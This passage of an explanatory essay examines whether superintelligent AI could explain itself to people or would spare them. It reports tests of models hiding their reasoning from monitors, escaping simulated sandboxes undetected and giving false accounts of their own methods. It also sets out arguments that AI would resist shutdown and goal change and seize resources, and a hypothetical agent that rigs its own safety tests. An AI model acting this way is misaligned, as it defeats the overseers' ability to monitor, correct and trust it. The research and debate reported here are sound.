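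So far this looks like a gap of degree, unlike the one that keeps a swallow from understanding a mortgage. One of Claude's suggestions for the Riemann proof concerned a chain of mathematical transformations used to study a sum over the numbers up to X. Claude proposed making the chain √X steps long. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" He hadn't thought of the idea, but it seemed natural to him once he saw it.

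But machines are doing much of the explaining. Claude wrote the shorter versions of the code, and Rubinstein had help from three AI systems. This is fairly safe in mathematics, because people can compare an explanation with a proof that Lean has already checked.

Machines may also produce results faster than people can understand them. Since September, AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems. In *Even more on AI and math* (aifails), a researcher expects many proofs that people won't understand, if only because they don't have time to read them. The researcher needed years of work on related results to produce one recent proof, and wonders whether that work would have seemed worthwhile if a button could have produced the proof instead. If people stop doing such work, the gap in understanding could widen even if the machines don't improve.

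Even before AI got involved, some mathematics was too hard for all but a few people to understand. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that in 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked specialists to check one of his proofs by computer because nobody else knew the area well enough. It took them half a year to confirm that he was right. If a greater mind's reasons were as hard to follow as Scholze's proof, humanity might understand them only in the sense that a dozen people did, and everyone else would have to trust those people.

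### Reading a model's reasoning

Someone could understand every step of the Riemann proof without learning what Claude would do if Anthropic tried to retrain it, because finding out what a mind wants is a separate task. One of the main ways to investigate a model's motives is currently to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes two things a monitor may look for in a model's chain of thought: the steps the model took, such as using a particular theorem, and its reasons for behaving as it did. A record could list every step correctly and still leave out the reasons.

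The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has found that this source of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

One such property is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model had managed only 6-minute problems, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

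Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In tests reported in March 2026, researchers told 13 models to alter their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. By October, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time on reasoning of moderate length, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These models were following instructions, so the figures measure only their ability to do this. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, and it has no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

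AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, which that figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring still works fairly well, but people have less reason to rely on it than a year ago.

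Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly, so that they don't have to rely on what the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

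The researchers could see that this explanation was false. But their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is much simpler than deciding whether to obey an instruction. In practice, overseers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

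None of this suggests that current models have motives that humans lack the concepts to understand. People are more like the makers of the secret paperclip machine than like the swallow, because they are losing an easy way to find out about motives they would probably understand.

### True explanations and convincing ones

A greater mind that wanted to explain itself could probably explain a lot. A parent can tell a five-year-old that the medicine tastes horrible but will make her ear stop hurting. That leaves out the pharmacology, but it is true and tells the child most of what matters to her. People might likewise be content to know what a machine intended to change, whether anyone would get hurt, and whether they could stop it later. But whoever simplifies an explanation decides what to leave out, and the child can't tell whether the parent has omitted something she would have minded.

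Language also exposes people to a danger that birds don't face. A greater intelligence that could explain itself to people could also mislead them, whereas a person can't talk a swallow into abandoning its nest with a false story, because the swallow wouldn't understand it.

It might do so without intending to deceive. The model that said it had carried the 1 had presumably learned from human writing how people describe addition, and had no access to its own method. People do much the same. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to pick the one furthest to the right, but they said they had chosen it for its quality.

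Anthropic tested models for false explanations in 2025 by slipping hints into exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often invented arguments for those answers. But an explanation that omits the hint isn't always false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

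A plausible explanation can mislead an AI inspector too. AISI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in the records of a simulated security exercise, all of which came from GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning gave innocent-sounding grounds for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious.

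OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison covered or why the inspector got worse, and Exame mentions other tests in which reading the reasoning helped catch problems. Inspectors should still use a model's reasoning, which can be useful, but check it against other evidence, as they would a suspect's statement.

The experiment with hints shows one way to check a model's stated reasons. The researchers changed one feature of the situation, saw the answer change, and compared this with what the model had written. They didn't need to understand everything the model was doing. Similarly, if a machine says it is draining marshes to prevent malaria, people can find out whether it also drains marshes that have no mosquitoes. This works even when the machine is cleverer than the tester, just as a child can discover that her father's "magic" coin trick fails when he rolls up his sleeves.

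Such testing works only if the testers can control the machine's circumstances and the machine doesn't recognise the test. Current models recognise many tests, and a far greater mind would presumably recognise more. People would then need other machines to design the tests and judge the results.

The Lean kernels suggest that such help is more trustworthy when it comes from several independent sources. Mathematicians trust several kernels more than one because different people wrote them in different ways, so they are unlikely to share a mistake. AISI worries that models from the same family may share blind spots, and in the exercise where the inspector missed half the violations, one OpenAI model was checking another. Independent inspectors would help, but many developers train their models on similar human writing and reward them for answers that people like. All these models are therefore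 rewarded for explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they are true.

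## How an agent that bears no malice comes to do harm

Two parties can want entirely different things and never trouble each other, like a monk who copies manuscripts and the owls in his bell tower. So even if a superintelligence had goals that people could neither share nor understand, that alone wouldn't hurt anyone. The argument also needs a reason to expect those goals to conflict with people's.

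Two parties' aims can conflict when both use the same thing, as farmers and curlews both used the same bogs. One party may also harm the other while pursuing an unrelated aim, as people do when they install windows that birds fly into. Or the weaker party may get in the way. In January 2009 an airliner leaving New York hit a flock of Canada geese and had to land in the Hudson River. The authorities bore the geese no malice, but that summer they killed more than a thousand of them near the city's airports.

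People could get in a machine's way far more than geese can get in people's way. They could switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. This ability gives them some protection while the machine is weak, but it also gives the machine a reason to act against them once it is strong.

### Means that suit almost any end

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a harmless goal doesn't make a harmless system. Bostrom later developed the idea. One of his examples is a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, and the reasoning runs like this:

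1. The machine will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down.
2. It will calculate fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect the one it has.
3. Better reasoning and better technology would produce more digits.
4. So would more computers, and more energy and materials for them. Pi has no last digit, so the machine never has enough.
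5. People use some of that energy and material, and they might switch the machine off. It therefore has a reason to take what they use and to stop them interfering.

Very little of this depends on pi, and the same steps work for a machine that wants paperclips. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

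The machine might also behave well for years. Bostrom allows that cooperation could be its best way to get more digits, but if it ever expected to get more by destroying people, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second step in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. This seems right about the moment of change. But an agent that plans ahead still has the goal today, and can see that changing it tomorrow would mean fewer digits. Somebody saving for a house may lock her money away for the same reason.

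### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Gallow thinks Bostrom's thesis is wrong to infer that agents will probably pursue resources just because those resources would be useful.

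Some people reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. A machine might, for instance, hate to interrupt its calculations. That is a fair point about some costs, but greater ability also makes failure less likely, whatever the machine wants.

Gallow examines what follows from rationality alone by imagining a superintelligence with desires drawn at random. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one involves seizing a power station. He finds that it would have only three general biases: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

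The bias towards having more choices may matter more than Gallow allows. Suppose a traveller picks one of ten towns at random, and she can reach nine of them only by train. You can't tell which town she will pick, but you can be 90 per cent sure that she will buy a train ticket. Energy and computing power may be like the ticket, because so many plans require them. Gallow is right that having more choices isn't the same as having power in the ordinary sense, since the traveller's ticket deprives someone else of a seat only if the train is full.

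Gallow has replied to critics that his account of rationality is standard, and that anyone who objects should explain which desires a superintelligence is likely to have instead. The obvious candidates are the desires that training produces, but nobody knows those well enough to quantify them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an improvement, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

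Most real choices involve giving something up, so nobody can say what an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving about 8 per cent for each of the rest. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome should take the first, because it is then certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, because its chance of success is then 25 per cent instead of about 11.

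Near-absolute power avoids this difficulty, since it would suit both agents. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so readily that any of them could choose the toppings, which gives each absolute power over the pizza. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and won't give way.

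### From some power to catastrophe

Several researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can end up in any one of ten states, of which one is "off" and the other nine lie beyond a door. If you shuffle the agent's values among the ten states, the highest value lands on "off" only one time in ten. So under most assignments of those values, the agent does best by going through the door and avoiding shutdown.

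Thorstad replies by replacing "off" with what he calls Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, the same reasoning implies that ten agents in eleven will go there for good, and the danger disappears. Anyone who objects that a clever agent would see all 90 states as much the same is also conceding that counting states was never a good way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

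Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values reveals anything about the real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him any more dangerous. Belrose and Pope made a similar objection to counting possible minds.

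Thorstad's main complaint is that the argument for catastrophe requires agents to want much more than some power. He hopes to be paid every month, as most people do, but very few people seek permanent control over humanity, and most would find it unappealing even if they could have it. He thinks neither the theorems nor the informal arguments show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to that degree.

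Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds an earlier gap in Bostrom's argument, which he puts in three steps. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them.

Sharadin objects that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails the head of department or the dean, but not if he emails the college president. Emailing the head promotes his goal compared with emailing the president, but not compared with emailing the dean. Likewise, seizing every power station in a country might help a machine calculate pi compared with doing nothing, but it might not help compared with paying for electricity. Sharadin concludes that the second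 step is incomplete as it stands.

Whether a machine would buy electricity or steal it depends on how strong the machine is. Buying is much safer for a weak machine, but stealing might be quicker and cheaper for one that nobody could resist.

Sharadin also notes that philosophers have used the same kind of reasoning to reach hopeful conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that everyone with limited abilities sometimes needs help, whatever their goals, and so has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. A superintelligence might never need help from people, in which case it wouldn't have this reason.

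Together, these critics show that "the machine might want anything" does not by itself imply "it will probably destroy us". The danger could still be great. As Tarsney says, a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### When an objective leaves something out

Another way to study the problem is to suppose that people do give a machine a sensible goal but leave out something they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens under these assumptions:

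- People's welfare depends on several things, and more of any of them is better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can have more of one thing only by having less of another.
- The machine's objective rewards some of these things and gives no weight to the rest.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it gets as close as it can to the best possible one, and nobody changes the objective.

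Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its minimum. If some omitted thing were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the objective includes, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad for people, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it must be very bad. It assumes that, for any level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of welfare you name, the machine will eventually push people below it if the minimum for something it ignores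 is low enough. This is true whichever incomplete objective the designers choose.

Suppose people need two goods, x and y, that draw on the same 100 units of a resource, so x + y = 100. Their welfare is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good helps them less than the one before. The machine maximises x alone.

| x | y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
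| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Each further tenfold cut in y lowers people's welfare by about another 2.3, and welfare can fall without limit. The machine gains almost nothing from the last cuts, only 0.09 more units of x between the final two rows, but it makes them because it gives no weight to what people lose.

As the early rows show, a machine that starts with 20 units of x makes people better off with the first 30 units it adds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. Overall welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls. Designers who judged the system by its early results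 would think they had chosen a good objective.

How bad the outcome is depends on several of the assumptions:

- **The fixed total.** If the machine could get more x from an asteroid and leave y at 50, people would gain. But a machine that always wanted more x would take the asteroid and then take the 50 units as well, unless taking them cost it more than they were worth.
- **Unlimited optimisation.** If the machine stopped at 60 units of x, welfare would be 7.78, which is hardly worse than the best possible.
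- **No correction.** People who checked at 60 units could change the objective before they lost much.
- **The minimum.** If something guaranteed people 20 units of y, their welfare couldn't fall below 7.38.
- **The shape of welfare.** If welfare were simply x + y, it would be 100 however the machine divided the goods.

The result also depends on the machine giving y no weight at all, since one that gave y even a little weight would stop before y reached zero.

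Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, people can steadily raise their welfare if they keep updating the machine's objective to reward whatever matters most to them at the time. But the machine must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its objective. A far more intelligent machine might break the last two conditions, and the pi machine would have a reason to break the last one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves everything outside its objective untouched, which would prevent the loss too but is hard to build when nobody can list everything that matters.

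### How much divergence is enough

Some divergence from human values is almost inevitable, and most of it would be harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but not dangerous. He describes two kinds of divergence that would be serious enough to make a system willing to disempower people. The system might give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or it might care so much about some other goal that, in its judgment, an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

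Russell's best-known example has the second problem. In it, a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would be so crude. He put the case to GPT-4o, which refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. A language model could therefore already identify what was wrong with the plan in 2024, but a system can recognise such a flaw without being motivated to avoid it.

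A small error in an agent's objective can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple model, giving even a slight reward to a means can stop an agent from ever reaching the end. Suppose that reaching the end is worth 100 points but the agent must then wait about 1,000 turns before it can try again, for an average of about 0.1 points a turn. If the designers mistakenly award 5 points for every turn the agent spends at an intermediate stage, it will score highest by staying there for ever. People can make a similar mistake when they pursue money for its own sake.

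Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a capable enough agent, almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes will be wrong in a way that matters. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent makes the equipment less sensitive. Then it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A catastrophic blackout is now much more likely, whereas an agent that did nothing or acted at random would have been fairly harmless.

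Designers could fix that fault once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to list. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If p is one in a million, the designers must supply at least a million times D bits, roughly because most of the safe outcomes they describe will turn out to be impossible and the agent will need alternatives.

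The weakest assumption in this proof is that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People who learn that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can infer that one in Bradford would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to cases where judgements generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they expect the numbers to remain enormous. Language models seem to generalise much more than that, but nobody has shown that they generalise enough.

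### Modest and short-term aims

An agent with modest or short-term goals has much less reason to take over the world. Gallow gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. The agent might still run somebody over on the way, since a short-term goal doesn't prevent side effects.

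Limiting a machine's goal to a fixed quantity may not make it safe. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 100 paperclips, and it does so in its first hour. If it maximizes only the probability that it has succeeded, it can always recount them, build better instruments to check the count, and guard the pile against thieves. Each precaution makes success slightly more certain, so it has no reason to stop. Designers could instead have it accept any plan with a 99 per cent chance of success, but some of those plans may be reckless. If it chose among them at random, it could pick a reckless one, so it would also need a reason to prefer plans that disturb little.

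An agent with modest aims has less reason to gamble on seizing power. Suppose an agent values complete success at 1 and complete failure at 0, and an attempt to seize power would bring one or the other. If the agent expects 0.99 without trying, it should try only if its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, whereas an agent that expects 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10 per cent. So people would be safer with agents that are easy to satisfy and already fairly satisfied, as long as those agents weren't almost certain to win.

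Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about effort, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly mild conditions, however little designers can convey about what people want, some objective will leave people better off if the agent pursues it with limited force. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself.

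Limiting an agent also reduces the good it does. People want superintelligence largely for ambitious purposes, such as curing cancer, and competition pushes companies towards bolder agents. So people may build such agents even though modest ones are possible.

Modest aims can also add up to harm, as when people install windows and birds die flying into them. Millions of AI agents with small tasks could likewise do serious damage by using up land or electricity, or by changing things that people depend on without realizing they do. Unlike birds, people could complain, and an agent with only a small task to finish would have little reason to resist when they told it to stop.

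## Why a stronger party might spare a weaker one

An AI system might have a use for the land and electricity that people depend on, be strong enough to take them, and still leave people alone. People often treat birds this way, because they benefit from them, find them too much trouble to remove, or like having them around. If such a reason applied reliably to a superintelligence, people could be safe without controlling it. They might even be safe without understanding it, as long as the reason didn't depend on anything they had to know or do.

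### Trade

In parts of Mozambique, wild birds trade with people. The greater honeyguide eats beeswax but has trouble getting into a bees' nest, so it finds a honey-hunter and leads him to one. He smokes out the bees, takes the honey and leaves the wax. The bird does not know why he wants honey. He could easily kill it, but then he would have to find the next nest himself.

Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks people would trade with animals much more if they could talk to them. A common objection to the idea that a powerful AI might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Grace replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks underground, or leaving the kitchen when asked. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she supposes that a colony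 might want $5. She guesses that it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for that price, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

People can't force ants to do this work. They can't trade for it either, because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise long enough to keep it for five minutes. An AI system could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. People also wouldn't need to understand most of its thoughts to make a deal with it. Grace points out that "go over there and we won't kill you" would be an excellent deal for ants, and it involves no difficult ideas.

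But the weaker party must have something to offer. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. The law of comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to think that people could still find work then.

Suppose an AI system can make 1,000 widgets or 100 reports an hour, and a person can make one widget or half a report. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 widgets for each report it writes, while the person gives up only 2. Both gain if she writes reports and trades them to the AI for between 2 and 10 widgets each. At 6 widgets a report, she gets 3 widgets an hour instead of the 1 she could make herself, and the AI gives up 6 widgets for a report instead of 10. She can get at most 5 widgets an hour, because the AI would do better to write its own reports than to trade more than 10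 widgets for one.

She also needs food, warmth and somewhere to live. Suppose the AI could make 50 widgets an hour with the land and energy that sustain her. Trading with her gains it at most 4 widgets an hour, because half a report is worth 5 widgets to it and she won't work for less than the 1 widget she could make alone. If the AI is indifferent to her and can seize her land with little effort, it does better by seizing it.

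The AI might not even have to break the law to displace her. If she rents her land, she would have to pay 50 widgets an hour to outbid the AI for it, and her income is at most 5. If she owns the land and the AI respects her ownership, she can stay where she is, and any spare land would make her rich. The AI's respect for property therefore protects her, and the value of her work hardly matters.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses horses to argue that comparative advantage does not guarantee a weaker party's survival. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many went to the glue factory. The law of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that both parties will go on existing.

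Yudkowsky adds that Europeans who reached a new continent could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. They did both. The fur trade lasted for centuries, and each side understood quite well what the other wanted from it, but Native Americans still lost most of their land.

Honeyguides have also been losing human partners. Where people can buy sugar or keep bees in hives, fewer of them follow the birds to wild honey. Grace expects people to remain useful to AI systems for some niche tasks for a while, even after the systems become very powerful. That usefulness could give people valuable time, but it would protect them less as the machines improved.

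### Staying out of each other's way

Some partnerships in nature last even though one partner could eat the other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions the small cleaner fish that swim into predators' mouths and eat the debris on their teeth. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander among monkeys called geladas and leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch in the monkeys' company. None of these animals needs to understand what its partner is thinking. But the arrangement lasts only while the stronger animal has no better way to get the same benefit, so a predator that could clean its own teeth would have less reason to spare the fish.

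Other creatures survive near people because removing them is more trouble than it's worth. Most people will tolerate a wasps' nest at the far end of the garden, but not in a child's bedroom. An AI system might likewise work around people. Greater power wouldn't necessarily change this, because if it made killing people easier, it would probably make avoiding them easier too.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI system able to exterminate people would do so. But the system would have to keep avoiding people for as long as they existed, whereas it would have to exterminate them only once. People could also cause it more trouble than wasps cause them, above all by building another superintelligence. People's ability to retaliate would protect them best while the system was only somewhat stronger than they were.

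An AI system that wanted little might go away. Yudkowsky imagines one that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call it a failure and build a new one. So even if many possible minds would leave people in peace, developers would keep building new ones until they had one that stayed and worked hard.

### Caring a little

A superintelligence might be able to spare people while giving up very little. Yudkowsky supposes that one surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its light. If it left a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy. He compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't spend even that on a goal he has no interest in. Likewise, a machine that gives people's welfare no weight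 won't spare them just because the solar system is large.

Yudkowsky complains that people who lose this argument switch to saying that superintelligences will love us like parents. He asks why anyone who could make a machine care about people would also need the solar system to be large. One answer is that the two points work together, because a machine can care less about people and still spare them if doing so takes only a small share of its resources.

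Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us*, partly in reply to Grace, to explain why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them. In a 2023 exchange with him, Christiano questioned whether an AI would be that indifferent. He argued that people kill cows to get something else they want, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want, and the money people spend on rescuing rare birds supports this view.

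Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less than humans do. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating people well.

Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they wanted in precisely the right way. But he doubted that it would choose the right way. It might, for example, grant people's wishes, and only those who wished very carefully would end up alive and well. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

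The stronger party might also find a use for the resources that it likes slightly better than sparing the weaker one. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could set them on a path to learning the meaning of friendship, a change the fish might not want.

Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help somebody ask what would help, and try something else if the answer is "not that". This is a strong reply where the two sides can talk. Soares moved a little towards Christiano's view, and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit its own tastes. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because many could die in the conflict even if the winner cared about them slightly.

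Others in the discussion doubted that slight care would be enough. One pointed out that an AI that picked up a trace of kindness from people might also pick up a trace of their cruelty. Another loathes factory farming and would spend a lot to end it, but would not be troubled by a future without chickens, which shows that someone can care how a creature is treated without caring whether any exist.

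### How much a little care would buy

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. It gives x units to people and keeps the rest for other purposes. It puts a weight of w on people's share and 1 − w on its own. The size of x depends on both w and how the AI values each extra unit.

If its preferences are logarithmic, it maximises

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(100 − x).

The stronger party does best when one more unit would be worth the same to it whether the unit went to people or elsewhere. If w is the weight it gives people and x is their share of 100 units, this means w/x = (1 − w)/(100 − x). Solving for x gives x = 100w, so people's share matches their weight.

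If its preferences are linear, it maximises

wx + (1 − w)(100 − x).

Each unit the stronger party gives away now gains it w and loses it 1 − w, no matter how many it has already given. It therefore gives people everything if w is above one half and nothing if w is below one half.

| Weight on people (w) | Units for people, logarithmic | Units for people, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0 |
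| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

An agent might give some weight, w, to people's welfare and the rest to its own goals. If its preferences are logarithmic, it values each extra unit less as it gets more, so once it is rich enough it would rather give the next unit to people. If its preferences are linear, the billionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first, so getting richer never makes it more willing to share. On Yudkowsky's figures, a logarithmic agent dividing up the Sun's light would leave Earth its usual share if w were only about one in two billion, while a linear agent would leave Earth dark even if w were 0.49.

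The logarithmic formula favors the hopeful side. Because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero, the agent treats leaving people with nothing as infinitely bad, but an agent could care slightly about people without caring that strongly. If the agent valued people's share at ln(1 + x) and its own linearly, with the same weights, it would again give them nothing whenever w was below one half.

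A real mind may not have a single formula. Christiano suggests that some minds may be more like an economy of smaller agents, some of which are kind. Suppose one in a hundred of these agents cares about people. If each agent controls an equal share of the budget, people get 1% of it, even if all the agents have linear preferences, but if the agents decide everything by majority vote, people get nothing. Nobody knows which arrangement a trained superintelligence would resemble more.

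An AI that cared slightly about people could protect them even if they didn't understand it, but it would need to understand them well enough to know what they would count as help.

Carlsmith describes a less demanding kind of niceness, in which the stronger party gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake and respects their boundaries. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but a tolerant society doesn't seize the garages. An AI with the same attitude might think human bodies are a poor use of atoms and still leave them alone.

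Yudkowsky thinks niceness is contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and doesn't expect AI to have it by default. Carlsmith grants that Yudkowsky may be right. A tolerant AI would also have to decide what belongs to whom. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and people have mostly acted as if they don't. For example, a barn owner who mends the roof doesn't usually treat the swallows that nest there every spring as having a claim to the eaves.

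### Curiosity

According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that AI would by default be fascinated by people and protect them. Scientists look for simple explanations, and people often find simplicity beautiful, as in a symmetrical face. Schmidhuber therefore proposed building a superintelligence whose one overriding goal would be to find simple explanations for everything it observes. Since people produce science and art, he expected it to find them interesting and useful.

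Yudkowsky raised an objection with him at a conference in 2009. The machine could build devices that turn a short number, called a seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random, and then reveal the seed. Each time, something that had looked complicated would suddenly have a simple explanation. The devices could supply such explanations thousands or millions of times faster than conversation with people could.

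This defeats the proposal for that particular goal. But a machine that wanted to learn about the world wouldn't be satisfied by puzzles it had made up itself, and people would be among the most complex things it could study. Developers might therefore do better to make it curious about real things, if they knew how.

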